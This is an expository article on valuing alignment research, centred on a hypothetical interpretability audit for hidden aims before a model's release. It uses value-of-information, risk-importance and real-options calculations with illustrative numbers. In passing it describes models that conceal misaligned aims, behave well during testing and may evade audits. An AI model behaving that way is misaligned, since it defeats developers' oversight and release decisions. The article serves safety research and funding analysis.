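# Valuing alignment research that would create new safeguards: value of information and real options

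## Why a missing safeguard needs its own method of valuation

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Part of it aims to create new safeguards, which are tests, repairs or barriers that make a failure less likely or less harmful. Anyone comparing these projects with each other, or with other uses of the money, has to estimate what a safeguard would be worth before knowing whether anyone can build it. Two fields offer tools for this. Decision analysis, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, provides a way to value information by its effect on decisions. Real-options analysis, which grew out of finance, provides a way to value the freedom to continue or drop a project as results come in.

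Suppose a developer has trained a model and must decide whether to release it, but has no reliable way to find out whether the model has hidden aims. A research team proposes to build an audit based on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. The audit would check the model for hidden or unintended behaviour and either flag it or not. Should the developer pay for the research?

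The numbers in this example are illustrative. The developer's prior probability p that the model is seriously misaligned is 0.1. Releasing a sound model brings a benefit B of 1, releasing a misaligned one brings a loss L of 5, and holding the model back is worth 0. The research has a probability q of 0.3 of succeeding. A working audit would flag 60% of misaligned models (detection rate d = 0.6) and 10% of sound ones (false-alarm rate f = 0.1).

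### How a risk model scores its components

Engineers in the nuclear industry have long ranked safeguards using a risk model, which is a calculation of how failures combine to cause harm, with a probability for each. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) teaches the method in a training manual, and the NRC's *Introduction to Probabilistic Risk Assessment* lists three questions that such a model is used to answer: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. An event tree starts from an event and branches at each safety system, according to whether the system works. A fault tree works backward from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. The training manual's example is an instructor who may not turn up for class. The event tree starts at sunrise and branches at the alarm clock, the wake-up call, the car, and the lift or stairs.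 The wake-up call gets a branch only where the alarm clock has failed, since otherwise the instructor is already awake.

Once the tree has numbers, an analyst can change one component and run the calculation again. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the NRC, defined two scores of this sort. Risk reduction worth measures how far the risk would fall if a component were perfect, and they recommended it for choosing what to improve. Risk achievement worth measures how far the risk would rise if the component failed, and they recommended it for choosing what to maintain. Analysts now commonly pair risk achievement worth with Fussell-Vesely importance, which expresses the possible improvement as a share of present risk. Write R for the present risk, R⁺ for the risk with the component failed and R⁻ for the risk with the component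 perfect. Then:

- Fussell-Vesely importance = (R − R⁻) / R
- Risk achievement worth = R⁺ / R

(Strictly, Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of risk that runs through failure combinations containing the component. When failures are rare the two versions nearly agree.)

An audit that nobody has built is not in the tree, so it has no score. An analyst can give it one by entering it as a component that always fails. In the illustrative example, the risk is the probability that the developer releases a misaligned model, which is 0.1 if it releases without an audit. Because the audit is already entered as failing, assuming that it fails leaves the risk at 0.1. Its risk achievement worth is therefore 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, the same as for a component that has no effect on the risk. If the audit were perfect, the risk would fall to 0, so its Fussell-Vesely importance is 1, the maximum.

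The same missing audit therefore comes bottom of one ranking and top of the other. This is awkward because the cut-offs that turn scores into priorities are partly a matter of taste. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000), which advises the NRC, reported in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* that some applications class a component as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.1, if its risk achievement worth exceeds 100, or if the first exceeds 0.005 and the second exceeds 2.0. Other applications used different numbers, and some plant operators favoured one score over the other. The committee also warned that an incomplete risk model distorts every score. It preferred that analysts calculate each option's effect on the overall risk directly where they can.

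Fussell-Vesely importance is the closer of the two scores to what a research funder needs, since it concerns improvement. But it measures the effect of a perfect audit that is certain to be built. Any other perfect barrier on the same path to harm would also score 1, whether the research behind it had a one-in-two or a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. In the example, a working audit would miss 0.4 of misaligned models, so the risk would fall to 0.04 if the developer held back every flagged model. The research has a 0.7 chance of failing, which makes the expected risk 0.082, a cut of 18 percent rather than the 100 percent that the score implies. The corrected figure still assumes that the developer acts on flags, and it leaves out the cost of the research and the sound models that the audit would hold back by mistake.

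Once a working audit was in service, its risk achievement worth would be 0.1 / 0.04, or 2.5, but the funding decision would have been made long before.

### When a change in risk changes a decision

A risk estimate is usually compared with a limit, such as the highest risk at which a space agency will launch. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, point out that the usual importance measures do not show whether an event can change the overall decision. They propose a measure that combines the present risk, the importance scores and the limit. An analyst who already has a component's risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth can compute it without running the model again. They apply it to a loss-of-coolant accident at the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in Idaho.

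Information about an event matters only if it can move the risk across the limit. Suppose the present risk is acceptable and an analyst could learn for certain whether some component will fail. Learning that it will fail raises the risk to R⁺, and learning that it won't lowers the risk to R⁻. If both are under the limit, the decision-maker does the same thing either way, so the information has no value.

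The release decision has a limit of this kind. Releasing the model is worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 5, which reaches zero when p is one in six (about 0.167). This is a break-even value, the value of an input at which the preferred choice changes. At a prior of 0.1, releasing is worth 0.4, more than holding back, so release is the default action, what the developer would do without the new safeguard. If the developer uses two filters on the training data, failure of the first might raise the probability of misalignment from 0.1 to 0.15, and failure of the second might raise it to 0.2 (these numbers are also illustrative). The filters' risk achievement worths, 1.5 and 2, look similar, but only the second failure would raise the probability above the break-even value and stop the release. Checking the first filter therefore has no value for this decision, because the developer would release the model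 even after learning that the filter had failed.

In *On the relationship between safety and decision significance*, Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith (2018) call a component safety significant if it has a large effect on the risk, and decision significant if its failure or success can turn an acceptance into a rejection. They studied when the first property implies the second, and applied the results to a NASA risk model. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) traces the older idea of ranking inputs by their effect on a decision to Felli and Hazen, who proposed it for medical decisions in the late 1990s, and to Pörn, who proposed it for safety assessments around the same time. The idea was taken up in medicine but, according to *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025), largely not in engineering and environmental practice.

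The threshold test gives the wrong answer, though, for a missing audit, modelled as one that always fails. The risk stays at 0.1 if the audit fails and is 0 if it is perfect. Both figures are below one in six, so the developer releases either way and the audit appears to be worthless. The test goes wrong because it treats the audit as a component whose condition the developer might learn, whereas an audit is useful because it sorts models. On these numbers, the average model is safe enough to release, but a flagged model may not be, and the developer would want to know which one it has. Borgonovo and Cillo's measure works for the events it was built for, which are those a risk model already contains. Valuing the audit means applying their principle to the flags that the audit would produce.

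### What research can add to a decision

Research can improve a release decision by informing a choice among existing actions, adding a new signal, or adding a new action. Each of these calls for a different calculation.

A study of how often a certain training method produces misaligned models creates no new tool, and the developer still has to choose between releasing and holding back. The study is valuable if its result could raise p from 0.1 to above one in six. Decision analysts define the value of information as the expected gain from choosing after seeing a signal instead of before. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that no investigation of an uncertainty can be worth more than fully resolving it.

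The interpretability audit would give the developer a new signal about the model awaiting release, but only once the research has produced a working audit and the developer has run it on that model. Value-of-information analysis still applies, but it has to include the probability that the research succeeds, since the signal may never exist. A working audit can also be reused on later models, whereas the study's answer may become outdated when the training method changes.

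Other research would give the developer a new action. For example, a team might look for a repair that removes a hidden aim from a trained model. The developer could then release the model, hold it back, or repair and release it. If the repair took few resources and did no harm, the developer could apply it to every model without an audit. The benefit of such a repair is a value of control, which is the expected gain from being able to set an uncertain quantity instead of accepting whatever value it has. Repair and audit may also be worth more together than apart, since a flag is more useful to a developer who has an option besides shelving the model. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards made the general point about plant equipment that parts that look insignificant individually can be significant as a group.

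*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) discusses both the value of information, which it credits to Howard in 1966, and the value of control, which it credits to Matheson in 1990. Both can be positive for things that the decision-maker has no means of observing or controlling. A pilot whose altitude sensors are beyond repair would still gain from knowing the altitude, and a chess player would gain from the power to make the opponent resign. Carey and colleagues wanted to predict how agents behave, so they saw this as a defect and proposed narrower definitions. For valuing research, however, these cases are the starting point. The developer would gain today from knowing whether its model is misaligned, but it has no instrument that can detect this. The size of that gain is the most the audit research could be worth, and the research's success probability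 and the audit's detection and false-alarm rates determine how much less it is worth.

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a later action such as continuing, dropping or using a project. Real options occur across the three kinds of payoff. A developer that funds one year of work on the audit buys the right to fund a second year, and can stop if the early results are poor. A finished audit is also an option, because nobody has to run it.

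Some of these methods will be too elaborate for a small grant. According to a report on prioritisation held by the NRC, the full set of formal tools may not be warranted in every case. The report's two main themes are how uncertainty affects decisions and the need to formulate the alternatives carefully. The second is easy to overlook. For example, an analyst who lists only "release" and "hold back" as alternatives has already assumed that a repair is worth nothing.

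### How far AI risk models have come

All of these calculations need a probability of harm, but the models that would estimate it for advanced AI are immature. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that the field has no consensus on what the state of the art is. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act nonetheless calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers who sign it, without defining the term.

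Part of the difficulty is that the nuclear method depends on breaking a system into parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that neural networks cannot be divided into components with known failure rates, and that an AI system may fail in ways that no one included in the tree. In their own framework, assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Broad bands suit the limited evidence, but they are too coarse for the threshold reasoning above. A band from 0.01 to 0.1 puts the developer below the threshold of one in six, but a band from 0.1 to 1 leaves the question open because it includes values on both sides.

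Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals, both of which share authors with the review. One builds scenarios step by step, estimates the risk without AI from historical data, and then asks experts how much AI raises the probability or harm at each step. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, to estimate whether a system crosses a set limit on risk. Developers of both have focused on misuse, mainly cyberattacks. Misalignment risk is harder to estimate because loss-of-control scenarios have no historical analogues to calibrate on, and the catastrophes that would test the predictions have not happened.

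The review finds that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, mainly because the number of pairs to estimate grows so fast (ten parameters make 45 pairs). For AI this is rarely justified, since capabilities tend to rise together. A model capable enough to do serious damage may also be good at hiding from an audit, and a risk model that multiplies the probabilities of damage and evasion as if they were unrelated will overrate the missing audit. The review also reports an emerging view among the workshop's participants that the field needs several models for different questions. A model that is useful for checking whether a limit has been crossed may be poor for working out which safeguard would help most.

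The second question may require less accuracy. Two risk models can give very different estimates of expected damage and still rank interventions in the same order, and Jackson and colleagues consider such agreement a good sign. A funder could use the ranking alone to choose between two research projects, but would still need estimates of how large the benefits are to decide whether either project is worth its cost.

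## Valuing an audit by the release decision it improves

A decision analyst values an audit by comparing what the developer would do with and without it, and estimating how much better the results would be, on average, with the audit. On this view, a safeguard is worth as much as it improves a specified decision. An audit could teach researchers a great deal about a model and still be worth nothing to the release decision if the developer would release the same models either way.

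### Origins of the method

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out the calculation for people who use statistics to make practical choices. They list the available acts, the possible states of the world, the experiments that could be run first and the possible outcomes of each experiment. They assign a utility to every combination and probabilities to the states and outcomes. They use the term terminal analysis for choosing an act after seeing a result, and preposterior analysis for deciding whether to run the experiment. Preposterior analysis involves working out the best act for each possible result, then averaging over the results. Valuing an audit before it exists is a preposterior problem, with the added difficulty that the audit may never become available.

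Raiffa and Schlaifer define the value of perfect information as the expected gain from learning the true state before choosing. They define the value of sample information as the expected gain from a real experiment, which usually leaves some doubt. The value of perfect information is the most anyone should spend on evidence, and they advise calculating it first because it is much easier to calculate than the value of sample information.

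Raiffa and Schlaifer defined the value of information in 1961, though Carey and colleagues credit it to Howard's 1966 article "Information Value Theory". Howard asked what a company preparing a bid should pay a clairvoyant to remove its uncertainty, an example that *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* retells with some updates.

Decision analysts soon applied the method to research spending. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), which reprinted the article, also includes papers on valuing a company's research and development and on choosing a balanced portfolio of projects.

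The method helps a funder of alignment research in three ways. It measures an audit, a repair and a study of training methods in a common unit, the expected gain in the decisions they affect. It sets an upper limit on the value of an audit before anyone knows how the audit would work. It also requires the funder to name the decision. Howard and Matheson write that most of the effort in a real analysis goes into finding and formulating the right problem and interpreting the results. They complain that people confuse decision analysis with decision trees, which they liken to confusing surgery with the scalpel.

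### The release decision step by step

All the numbers in the running example are illustrative. Without an audit, the developer releases the model, which is worth 0.4.

With perfect information, the developer would release the model if it was sound and hold it back if it was misaligned. The expected value of this policy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which is 0.5 more than releasing without the information. The information would change the decision only in the one case in ten where the model is misaligned, when it would avoid a loss of 5.

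The proposed audit is less reliable. It flags 60% of misaligned models and 10% of sound ones, which gives the following picture:

| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned (0.10) | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Sound (0.90) | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Total probability | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Chance that such a model is misaligned | 0.40 | 0.047 |
| Value of releasing such a model | −1.4 | 0.72 |

The developer would hold back a flagged model, since 0 is better than −1.4, and release any other. This policy is worth 0.81 × 1 − 0.04 × 5 = 0.61, so the audit adds 0.21. Holding back flagged models is right even though most of them are sound (0.09 against 0.06), because releasing a misaligned model loses five times as much as shelving a sound one.

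When release is the default action, the gain from acting on flags is

dpL − f(1 − p)B.

The first term is the expected loss that the audit averts, here 0.6 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.30. The second is the benefit that the developer gives up on sound models with a flag, here 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. If the second term is the larger, a sensible developer ignores the flags, and the gain is zero. A flag therefore changes the action only if

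d / f > (1 − p)B / (pL).

The right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and the audit's ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so the audit passes. An audit with the same detection rate could flag up to a third of sound models before its flags stopped changing the release decision.

If the audit produced a graded score, the same figure of 1.8 would set the cut-off. The developer should hold back a model whenever its score is more than 1.8 times as likely to come from a misaligned model as from a sound one. Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted the stakes to determine cut-offs in this way, and complained that statisticians of their day treated .05 and .95 with superstitious awe.

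The calculation so far assumes that the audit already exists. The research that would create it has a success probability q of 0.3, and if it fails, the developer's expected value is still 0.4. The expected gain from the research is therefore 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.063, before the costs of doing the research and running the audit. Even a flawless audit with the same chance of success would be worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. In units where releasing one sound model is worth 1, this release alone can't justify research that costs more than 0.063. If the audit would work equally well on ten similar releases, the expected gain rises to 0.63.

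Subtracting the cost of research from a reduction in harm requires a common unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer illustrate one way to get it with a clinic director who is considering a new drug with unpleasant side effects. The director can ask how much higher the new drug's cure rate would have to be to make up for the side effects, and then measure everything in patients cured. Similarly, a developer can ask at what probability of misalignment it would be indifferent between releasing and holding back. That break-even probability is B / (B + L), so an answer of one in six implies that L is 5 times B, and an answer of one in a hundred implies that L is 99 times B.

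### How the gain moves with the prior

Above a prior of one in six the default action changes. The developer holds models back, and the audit is useful because a clean result can persuade it to release one. The gain is then

(1 − f)(1 − p)B − (1 − d)pL,

which is the benefit from sound models that pass the audit, less the loss from misaligned ones that slip through. Both formulas give the same answer at the break-even value. The table shows the gain for a range of illustrative priors, with everything else in the example unchanged.

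| Prior p | Default action | Gain from perfect information | Gain from the audit | Audit gain × q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Release | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Release | 0.25 | 0.055 | 0.017 |
| 0.10 | Release | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.063 |
| 1/6 | Tie | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.125 |
| 0.20 | Hold back | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.096 |
| 0.30 | Hold back | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| 0.35 | Hold back | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

The gain is largest, at about 0.42, at the prior where the two actions have equal expected value, and it falls on either side. Below a prior of about 0.032, the developer would release even a flagged model, and above about 0.31, it would hold back even a model with a clean result. In both ranges this audit has no value for the release decision, although perfect information would still have some.

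The peak at the tie is a known feature of choices between two actions. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, traces it through earlier work on perfect and imperfect information. He adds that, with normally distributed payoffs, imperfect information also captures the largest share of the value of perfect information when the decision-maker is indifferent. The audit's share is also largest at the tie, where it is one half, equal to d − f, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The share is 42% at a prior of 0.1 and about 4% at 0.3.

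Rules of thumb about a test's quality can therefore mislead. In Bickel's example, an oil company expects a well to be worth $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and could buy a seismic survey for $2 million. Perfect information about the well would be worth $3.96 million to a company that cares only about the average outcome. The survey's correlation with the well's true value is 0.5, and Bickel's formula puts its value to such a company at about $0.83 million, because the company already leans toward drilling and a survey of this quality will seldom change its decision. A company that treated the 0.5 correlation as meaning "half as good as perfect information" would value the survey at about $2 million and might buy it.

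More uncertainty does not always make information more valuable, a result that Bickel credits to Gould. The developer is most uncertain when the prior probability of misalignment is 0.5, but the audit is worth nothing at that point because even a clean result would lower the probability only to 0.31, nearly twice the level at which the developer would release.

A larger potential loss can also make the audit worth less. At a prior of 0.1, raising L from 5 to 9 makes releasing and holding back equally good and raises the audit's gain to 0.45. Past that point the developer holds back by default, and once L exceeds about 20 the audit's gain is zero, because its clean results are too unreliable to justify a release. With L at 50, an audit with the same false-alarm rate would need to catch at least 84% of misaligned models to be useful. This assumes that the developer would actually hold such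 a model back. If it would instead release the model unless the audit flagged it, the original audit would avert an expected loss of 3 and reduce the expected benefit by only 0.09.

Which of two audits is better can depend on the prior. Suppose a stricter audit than the one in the example catches 90% of misaligned models but flags 40% of sound ones (again, illustrative numbers). The two audits are worth the same at the tie between releasing and holding back. At a prior of 0.1, the original audit gains 0.21 and the stricter one 0.09. At a prior of 0.3, the original gains 0.03 and the stricter one 0.27. A developer inclined to release needs reliable flags, while one inclined to hold back needs reliable clean results, so researchers choosing between the two designs would need to know which way the developer leans.

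Valuing an audit this way requires a prior probability that a frontier model is seriously misaligned, and nobody knows that probability. Raiffa and Schlaifer addressed the same objection to priors in general. They note that people with quite different priors will often choose the same act once the evidence is in. In the example, everyone with a prior between 0.032 and 0.31 would hold back flagged models and release the rest. But Raiffa and Schlaifer warn that the decision whether to gather evidence at all depends critically on the prior whenever each round of evidence has a substantial cost of its own. The people who agree on how to act on the audit's results would value the audit itself at anything from almost nothing to 0.42. Raiffa and Schlaifer conclude that the decision-maker has to settle on a prior that reflects its best judgment, however much it might want more evidence first. A funder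 who refuses to state a prior still has to decide whether to fund the research, and either choice makes sense only under some priors.

### Applying the method to interpretability

Interpretability researchers have long said that their work should inform people who make decisions. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that models often serve to give people useful information, and that an interpretation can help with this even if it doesn't explain how the model works internally. For example, a diagnostic model might point a doctor to similar past cases. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, object that researchers usually judge explanations by measures only loosely connected to their purpose, such as faithfulness to the model or users' reported understanding. They propose to value an explanation by how much it improves performance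 on a stated decision task. Like the developer's problem, this task consists of a set of actions, an unknown state, a prior and a score for each outcome.

Hullman makes the case to her fellow researchers in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*. She recalls a talk in which Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, compared the field to the discovery of the microscope. The comparison suggests basic science, which need not inform a known decision. Others, including a group at Google DeepMind, now want to judge interpretability methods by their performance on concrete tasks. Hullman agrees but thinks "concrete task" is too vague. For example, an instruction to detect toxic training data doesn't specify what the auditor can see, how common such training is or how the researchers score mistakes. Without those details, a poor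 result might mean that the method failed, the task was too hard or the participants were trying to maximise a different score.

The microscope comparison does show a limit of the method. A calculation based on one release decision leaves out the instrument's other uses, including those nobody has thought of. An analyst can add other decisions, but only ones they can identify.

Guo and colleagues define three measures of an explanation's value:

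- **Theoretic value** is how much better an ideal reasoner would score with all the information about a case than with the prior alone. It is the most that anyone could gain.
- **Human-complementary value** is how much better an ideal reasoner would score with all that information than with only the decisions that people make unaided. It leaves out whatever people have already worked out for themselves.
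- **Behavioural value** is how much people's average score actually changes when researchers give them the explanation, ideally by random assignment.

The first two can also be calculated for the explanation alone. The 0.21 in the running example is such a figure because it is the gain to an ideal reasoner who has the prior and sees only the flag.

The human-complementary value can be much smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer's existing tests already catch half of the misaligned models without any false alarms, and that the audit catches 60% of the ones they miss. Existing practice is then worth 0.9 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.65, and adding the audit raises this to 0.71. The audit now adds 0.06, compared with 0.21 before, and multiplying by q gives 0.018.

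The behavioural value is the hardest of the three to predict. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. Their reanalysis of two experiments suggests one reason, which is that explanations sometimes add little to what people already know. In the first experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Unaided, they did little better than someone who knew only the prior, so an explanation could add a lot. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the second, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people had not picked up from the text, and accuracy changed by between −2 and 1 percentage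 points. Guo and colleagues note that a calculation made beforehand would have predicted the disappointing result.

In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting words at random also raised accuracy by 7 points, with a confidence interval that overlaps the one for the real highlights. Some of the improvement from the real highlights may therefore have had nothing to do with the content of the explanation. This is a reason to include a sham version when testing an alignment audit, so that researchers can tell whether auditors benefit from the findings or only from looking harder.

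### A toy alignment audit

Guo and colleagues also apply their framework to a small alignment audit, inspired by an exercise in which Marks and colleagues had auditors look for a model's hidden objective. Guo's team trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test case, they picked one of the two models at random, gave it a text and recorded its continuation. The auditor had to say whether that model had been trained on toxic comments.

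The auditor had help from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's internal activity into many features, each of which responds to some pattern in the text. A language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote a short description of each feature. Qwen3-14B also played the auditor, and no human took part. It read the text and the continuation and answered yes or no, both with and without the descriptions of the one to five most important features.

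For an ideal reasoner, the value of the explanations rose as the number of features increased from one to three, then levelled off. At three, the features alone provided nearly all the value that the estimated ceiling allowed, falling short by about 4% of the total. The simulated auditor benefited much less. One or two features did not improve its accuracy, three improved it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 and five by 4. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor was failing to extract available information, and suggest that training might help.

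The experiment usefully demonstrates the method, but it provides little evidence of how well people would do. A language model's blind spots may differ from a human auditor's, and this one read descriptions it had written itself. The model was also told it was a security analyst only in the version with features. This probably does not explain the improvement, because the version with a single feature had the same wording and showed no gain. The simulated auditor also judged one text at a time, whereas a real auditor could run many texts through the same model and accumulate small amounts of evidence from each.

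The choice of score matters more when someone uses such a result in a release decision. Guo and colleagues score the auditor on accuracy, which counts a missed toxic model and a false alarm as equally bad. In the running example, the proposed audit is worth 0.21 because the developer loses more by releasing an unsound model than by holding back a sound one. Accuracy would make the audit seem useless. At the prior of 0.1, it gives the right verdict on 87% of models, while a developer who assumed that every model was sound would be right on 90%.

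The value of an accuracy gain also depends on whether it comes from better detection or fewer false alarms. If the two models came up equally often in the toy audit, a 4-point gain in accuracy corresponds to a rise of 0.08 in d − f. In the running example, raising d − f by that much on the original audit would be worth 0.04 if the gain came entirely from better detection and 0.072 if it came entirely from fewer false alarms. A researcher who wants the result to be useful to a developer should report the detection and false-alarm rates separately.

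Guo and colleagues offer a partial remedy for uncertainty about the score. In a two-way choice, the stakes set the probability at which the decision-maker switches from one action to the other. Scoring by accuracy puts this switching point at one half, while the developer's is one in six. If one audit is worth at least as much as another at every possible switching point, it is at least as good for any decision about the same question, so people can compare the two without agreeing on the stakes. Otherwise, which audit is better depends on the decision, as with the original and suspicious audits. The remedy works better for comparing audits than for valuing one. At a prior of 0.1, a developer whose switching point is below 0.047 or above 0.4 would ignore the example's audit, so the audit's guaranteed value across all switching points is zero.

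### What an explanation adds for an ideal reasoner

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both, because the reasoner could have worked out the explanation itself. This seems to leave interpretability with little to offer. Hullman concludes that the task determines the best achievable performance, and no method of explanation can raise it.

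The result holds for the cases that explanation research usually studies. Suppose a doctor uses a known classifier on a chest X-ray to help determine whether a patient is ill. A heat map made from the X-ray and the classifier's prediction can't add any information about the patient beyond what they already contain. It may make that information easier to use, which Guo and colleagues regard as the main reason to provide it.

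The proof assumes that, once the input and output are fixed, the explanation is the same whatever the unknown state. That assumption can fail when an auditor reads a model's internals, because the state is a fact about the model itself. In the toy audit, the state is which of the two models produced the text. Suppose that both respond to a harmless prompt with exactly the same words. Someone who sees only the text learns nothing about which model wrote it. But the features active inside the two networks could still differ, and an auditor who saw them could tell the models apart. The explanation would then depend on the state even with the input and output fixed, so the proof would not apply. The developer in the running example is worried about a case of this kind, in which a model with hidden aims behaves well during testing.

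The toy experiment can't show how much the internals added. Guo and colleagues estimate the ceiling by sorting the test cases into groups, first by explanation and output, then by input within each of those groups. The estimated ceiling therefore includes whatever the features revealed. A better test would compare an ideal reasoner who has only the text with one who also has the features.

The result still holds if we count the model's weights, the numbers that determine everything it computes, as information the reasoner already has. An ideal reasoner could then calculate the features, and the explanation would again be redundant. But the audit would then be worth nothing to an ideal developer, since every developer has its own model's weights. Real developers can't interpret the weights, so research that produces a working audit turns information they already have into a form they can act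 on. The valuation captures this gain only if the baseline is what the actual developer would do without the audit. The running example does this by taking release at a prior of 0.1 as the default.

Guo and colleagues describe several ways people fall short of the ideal, and an explanation can help with some of them. Some people perceive the evidence imprecisely, and an explanation can give them a clearer signal for less effort. Others form the right beliefs but choose badly, and an explanation may help them judge when to rely on a model's prediction. But people who don't know how the evidence relates to the truth have no grounds for trusting an explanation either, unless it states the answer outright. A developer would be in this last position if it received a flag from an audit that nobody had tested on models known to be misaligned. Without some estimate of d and f, it couldn't tell whether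 their ratio was above 1.8, and therefore whether to hold the model back.

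## Valuing research as an option that can be dropped

The expected gain of 0.063 in the running example was calculated as if the audit research were a single purchase that either succeeds or fails. Funders more often pay in instalments and see results along the way. A funder that can stop after a bad result may find a programme worth starting even if paying for all of it in advance would lose money on average.

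McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004), in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, trace interest in real options to Miller and Modigliani's 1961 observation that a firm's market value consists of the cash its present assets will generate and its opportunities to grow. Myers, who coined the term "real option" in 1977, treated the growth opportunities as options because a firm can later buy more productive capacity but doesn't have to. An analyst who leaves these options out will undervalue the investments that create them. Early interpretability work may be a similar investment. It may not improve any release decision by itself, but it gives a research group the chance to build an audit later.

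### The right to stop

Suppose the audit research has two stages (the numbers are illustrative). Stage one costs 0.02 and looks promising with probability 0.4. If it does not look promising, success is impossible. Stage two costs 0.06 and, if stage one looked promising, produces a working audit with probability 0.75. The overall success probability q is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, as before, and a working audit still adds 0.21 to the release decision.

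A funder that commits the full 0.08 at the start can expect 0.3 × 0.21 − 0.08 = −0.017. A funder that can stop after stage one can expect

−0.02 + 0.4 × (0.75 × 0.21 − 0.06) = 0.019.

The right to stop is worth the difference, 0.036, because the funder saves 0.06 in six cases out of ten. With that right, the funder should start a programme that it should otherwise reject. If the funder had to commit in full, a working audit would have to be worth at least 0.267 to justify the research, and the right to stop lowers that minimum to 0.147.

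The gain depends on what the funder learns from stage one and on the order of the stages. If the funder learned nothing from stage one, the programme would be worth −0.017 again, because the funder would have no reason to use its right to stop. If the team could do the expensive stage first and the cheap, more doubtful stage second, the programme would be worth −0.06 + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.21 − 0.02) = −0.012, even with the right to stop in between. A team that wants staged funding should therefore begin with the cheap test that is most likely to end the project.

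Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a general stopping rule. In their model the funder pays costs as it goes, collects the benefit only after completing every stage, and can quit at any time. Each stage reveals part of the final benefit. At any point the funder's estimate of that benefit follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and σ shrinks in proportion to C, the expected cost of finishing. The funder should continue if and only if

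C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of all the values of Y that are at least μ. It rises with μ and also with σ, so the more uncertain the benefit, the lower the expected benefit that the funder should accept. Once σ exceeds about 1.25 times C, the funder should continue even at an expected benefit slightly below zero, before subtracting any costs. It would never collect a negative benefit, because it would stop first.

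With the example's expected benefit of 0.063 and expected cost of 0.08, a funder following this rule would start the research if σ were above about 0.04. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the rule assumes that the benefit is normally distributed. Roberts and Weitzman justify that assumption by treating the benefit as the sum of many small contributions, but an audit that either works or doesn't has only two possible payoffs, and in the example the decisive evidence all arrives after stage one. A small decision tree fits such a case better than the formula. Roberts and Weitzman also assumed that uncertainty falls proportionally, partly, they admit, because economists knew so little about how research reduces it. Klein had suggested that uncertainty falls faster than the remaining cost, and Scherer that it often falls more slowly. This unknown is important to a funder of alignment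 research because the right to stop is worth most when early, inexpensive work removes most of the uncertainty.

Deciding whether to run a finished audit requires a different version of the model, because the developer could release without the audit. Roberts and Weitzman compare this kind of case to drilling for oil, where a seismic test beforehand can be worth buying even if the average well would lose money.

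### When more uncertainty adds value

The 0.21 payoff rests on a prior of 0.1. Suppose that new evidence will soon move the prior to one in six or to one in thirty, with equal chance. The average is still 0.1. By the formula in the previous section, the audit would be worth 0.42 in the first case and almost nothing in the second, which again averages 0.21. What this uncertainty does to the value of the research depends on when the funder learns which case it is in (illustrative numbers, with the second payoff rounded to 0):

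| When the funder learns the payoff | Value of the programme |
|---|---|
| Before stage one | 0.041 |
| Before stage two | 0.031 |
| After stage two | 0.019 |

A funder that learns the payoff before stage two can drop a promising project whose result nobody will need. The programme is then worth −0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5 × (0.75 × 0.42 − 0.06) = 0.031. If the funder learns the payoff only after stage two, it has already spent the money, and the value stays at 0.019. The funder should therefore commit at most the difference, 0.012, at the outset to a study that would reveal the payoff before stage two.

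Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, derives the same pattern for firms deciding whether to adopt AI systems. A firm in his model can deploy now, run a limited pilot, or wait. If the possible quality of future AI becomes more spread out while its average stays the same, piloting and waiting become more valuable, because the firm can decline to deploy if the technology disappoints. The value of deploying now doesn't change. Tewari is a venture investor and his paper is theoretical work on business software, so it supports the arithmetic but provides little evidence about how safety research works.

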